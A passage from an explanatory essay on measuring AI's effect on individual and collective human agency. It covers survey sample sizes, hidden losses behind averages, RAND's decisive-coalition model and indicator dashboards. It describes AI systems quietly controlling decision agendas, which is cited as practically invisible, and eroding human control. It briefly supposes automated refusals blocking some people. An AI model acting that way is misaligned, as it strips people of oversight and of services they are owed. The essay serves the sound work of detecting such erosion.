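Here d is the change measured in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. With d = 0.1, the survey needs about 1,570 people in each of the two rounds, or 3,140 interviews in total. Detecting a change half as large would take four times as many.

If the researcher interviews the same people twice, each person serves as their own comparison. The formula then includes r, the correlation between their first and second scores:

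n = 2 × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

With r = 0.6, this comes to about 630 people and 1,260 interviews. That correlation is slightly optimistic. In *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019) calculated 464 correlations from 20 medical trials in which patients rated their own health. The average was 0.50, the middle half lay between 0.41 and 0.60, and correlations were lower when the two ratings were further apart in time. The survey would need about 785 people at a correlation of 0.5, and about 940 at 0.4.

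In practice both designs need more people. If 30 percent of people drop out between interviews, the researcher has to recruit 900 to keep 630. Surveys often interview people in clusters to save on travel, and neighbours tend to give somewhat similar answers. With 20 people per neighbourhood and a correlation of 0.05 between neighbours' answers, each separate sample has to be 1.95 times as large, or about 3,060 people. *Panel surveys*, a guide from the Swiss social science centre FORS, warns that following the same people is expensive and that useful results may take at least three rounds.

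These numbers are enough to detect a fall, but attributing it to AI requires a comparison group. By the formulas in Walters and colleagues, a study at r = 0.6 needs about 1,000 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between people who adopt an assistant and people who don't, even with the more efficient of two methods of adjusting for first scores.

### What an average can hide

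Suppose 90 percent of people gain 0.2 points of control because an assistant saves them time, and the other 10 percent lose 1.8 points because they can't get past automated refusals. The average change is zero, so tracking the average would not reveal the losses, however large the sample.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) addresses a related problem in designing AI systems that try to protect people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide variety of goals. Its measures combine the power of many individuals and account for how fairly it is distributed, but the paper acknowledges that a system using them might still shift power from some people to others.

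Researchers who publish only an average make this kind of trade-off without showing it. Losses can be easier to find if they also publish the scores of people near the bottom and the proportion whose scores fell substantially, separately for money, work, housing and health. If a fifth of adults rely heavily on AI and lose 0.5 standard deviations, while nobody else changes, the national average falls by 0.1. A panel of 630 people would contain about 126 heavy users, several times the number needed to detect a fall of 0.5 among them.

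Some scores will fall by chance. With a standard deviation of two points and a correlation of 0.6 between the two rounds of scores, about 13 percent of people would drop by two points or more even if the average stayed the same. To estimate how much of this is noise, the researcher can question some people again after two weeks. If 6 percent drop that far in that time, probably only about 7 percent have had a more lasting fall.

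### Good individual scores and lost collective influence

Managers of a warehouse that needs 300 workers have to take notice when those workers threaten to walk out. Suppose the warehouse replaces nearly all of them with machines, and they find pleasant jobs elsewhere. Each could report as much control over life as before, manage a household unaided, and choose freely among employers. But together they have lost their influence over how the warehouse treats people, and a survey of individuals would not have measured that loss.

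*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that control by humanity as a whole is fundamentally different from control by a person or a firm, because nobody is in charge and common goals emerge from the interaction of billions of people and institutions. This form of control has been fairly resilient, partly because people and institutions tend to fail in different ways. If millions of people take good advice from the same AI model, each may make better decisions, but they all become prone to the same mistake.

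Sharma and colleagues also suggest that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone because the teams are faster, even if their work doesn't reflect human values very well. People excluded from the economy or culture as a result would have fewer ways to act on their values, however clearly they saw the facts and knew what they wanted.

### RAND's model of a group decision

RAND, an American research organisation, has tried to measure collective influence directly. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle an outcome if they agree. It is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal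 ones have, and who those members are.

Three ways AI can erode human agency are that people lose their places in decisions, AI systems gain places, or AI systems control the agenda by shaping which options people see. For example, if five residents in a block of flats choose a roofer from ten bids by majority vote, some residents could lose their votes, AI systems could gain votes, or an AI system could choose which bids the residents see.

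| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five residents | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Two residents lose their seats | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Five residents and two AI systems, all voting | 35 | 4 | 5 |
| Five residents vote on an AI system's shortlist | 10 | 4 | 0 |

In the third row, the residents can still overrule the software, but four of the five now have to agree instead of three. In the last row, a roofer can win only if the AI system shortlists the bid and three residents vote for it, so the residents can't get a particular roofer hired without the AI. Someone who looked only at the votes would record no change from the first row. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Boudreaux, 2026) calls agenda control the most subtle of the three and says it would be practically invisible.

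The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This is alarming if the coalition consists of one AI system. But a jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, and each of them has a veto. The coalition's size and membership therefore matter as much as the number of coalitions.

### What data on individuals can add

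A committee's membership doesn't show whose judgment decides its votes. Suppose a committee has five residents, and two of them always vote as an AI system recommends. The system's recommendation then passes if just one other resident supports it, and fails only if the other three all oppose it. If a third resident also starts following the system, its recommendation always passes, even though the minutes still record five human votes.

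Measures of individuals can detect this. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. Planting a plainly bad bid would help show whether a low override rate reflects good recommendations or inattention.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, and that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. A test of unaided skill is relevant to the second recommendation because, if no resident can compare two roofing bids without the software, removing it would restore residents' votes but leave them with little ability to use them.

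Personal and collective measures can also give opposite results for the same person. Boudreaux says his own agency has grown in many ways, because AI lets him build apps and simulations he never thought he could make. He worries that he will tend to accept whatever a model gives him, so he now writes down his own ideas before asking it anything.

The model is easier to apply to a committee, which has a list of members and a voting rule, than to a housing market, which has neither. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) more simply represents effective human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but acknowledges that this leaves open how influence is distributed among people. A society could have the same score whether everyone had a little influence or a few people had most of it.

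### Existing attempts to track these trends

The website *Tracking AI Influence* aims to collect indicators of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems, along with related news. Its stated subject is the functions of society, not how well individuals can set and pursue goals.

*AI amplified democratic backsliding* describes an index for 27 countries with 29 indicators specific to AI and 88 about the general health of democracy. Its creators want to catch small, early signs of backsliding because they think the damage may be harder to reverse than in the past. But the index scores countries, so even a survey-based indicator would be included as a national figure. The index also rescales each indicator between the lowest and highest values observed. If its creators rescaled every year using only that year's values, a decline of the same size in every country would leave the scores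 unchanged.

RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making. These would start with the model and the decisions it is used in, whereas a national survey starts with people and can include those who never use AI. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks when effects on individuals add up to a loss of influence for institutions and society, and calls for indicators of how much influence people retain. Researchers can answer that question only if they have both kinds of data for the same places and years. A dashboard could begin by showing, each year, the proportion of adults who can pay a month's bills correctly without AI, broken down by age and income, alongside the proportion of letting agents who allow a person to overrule their software.
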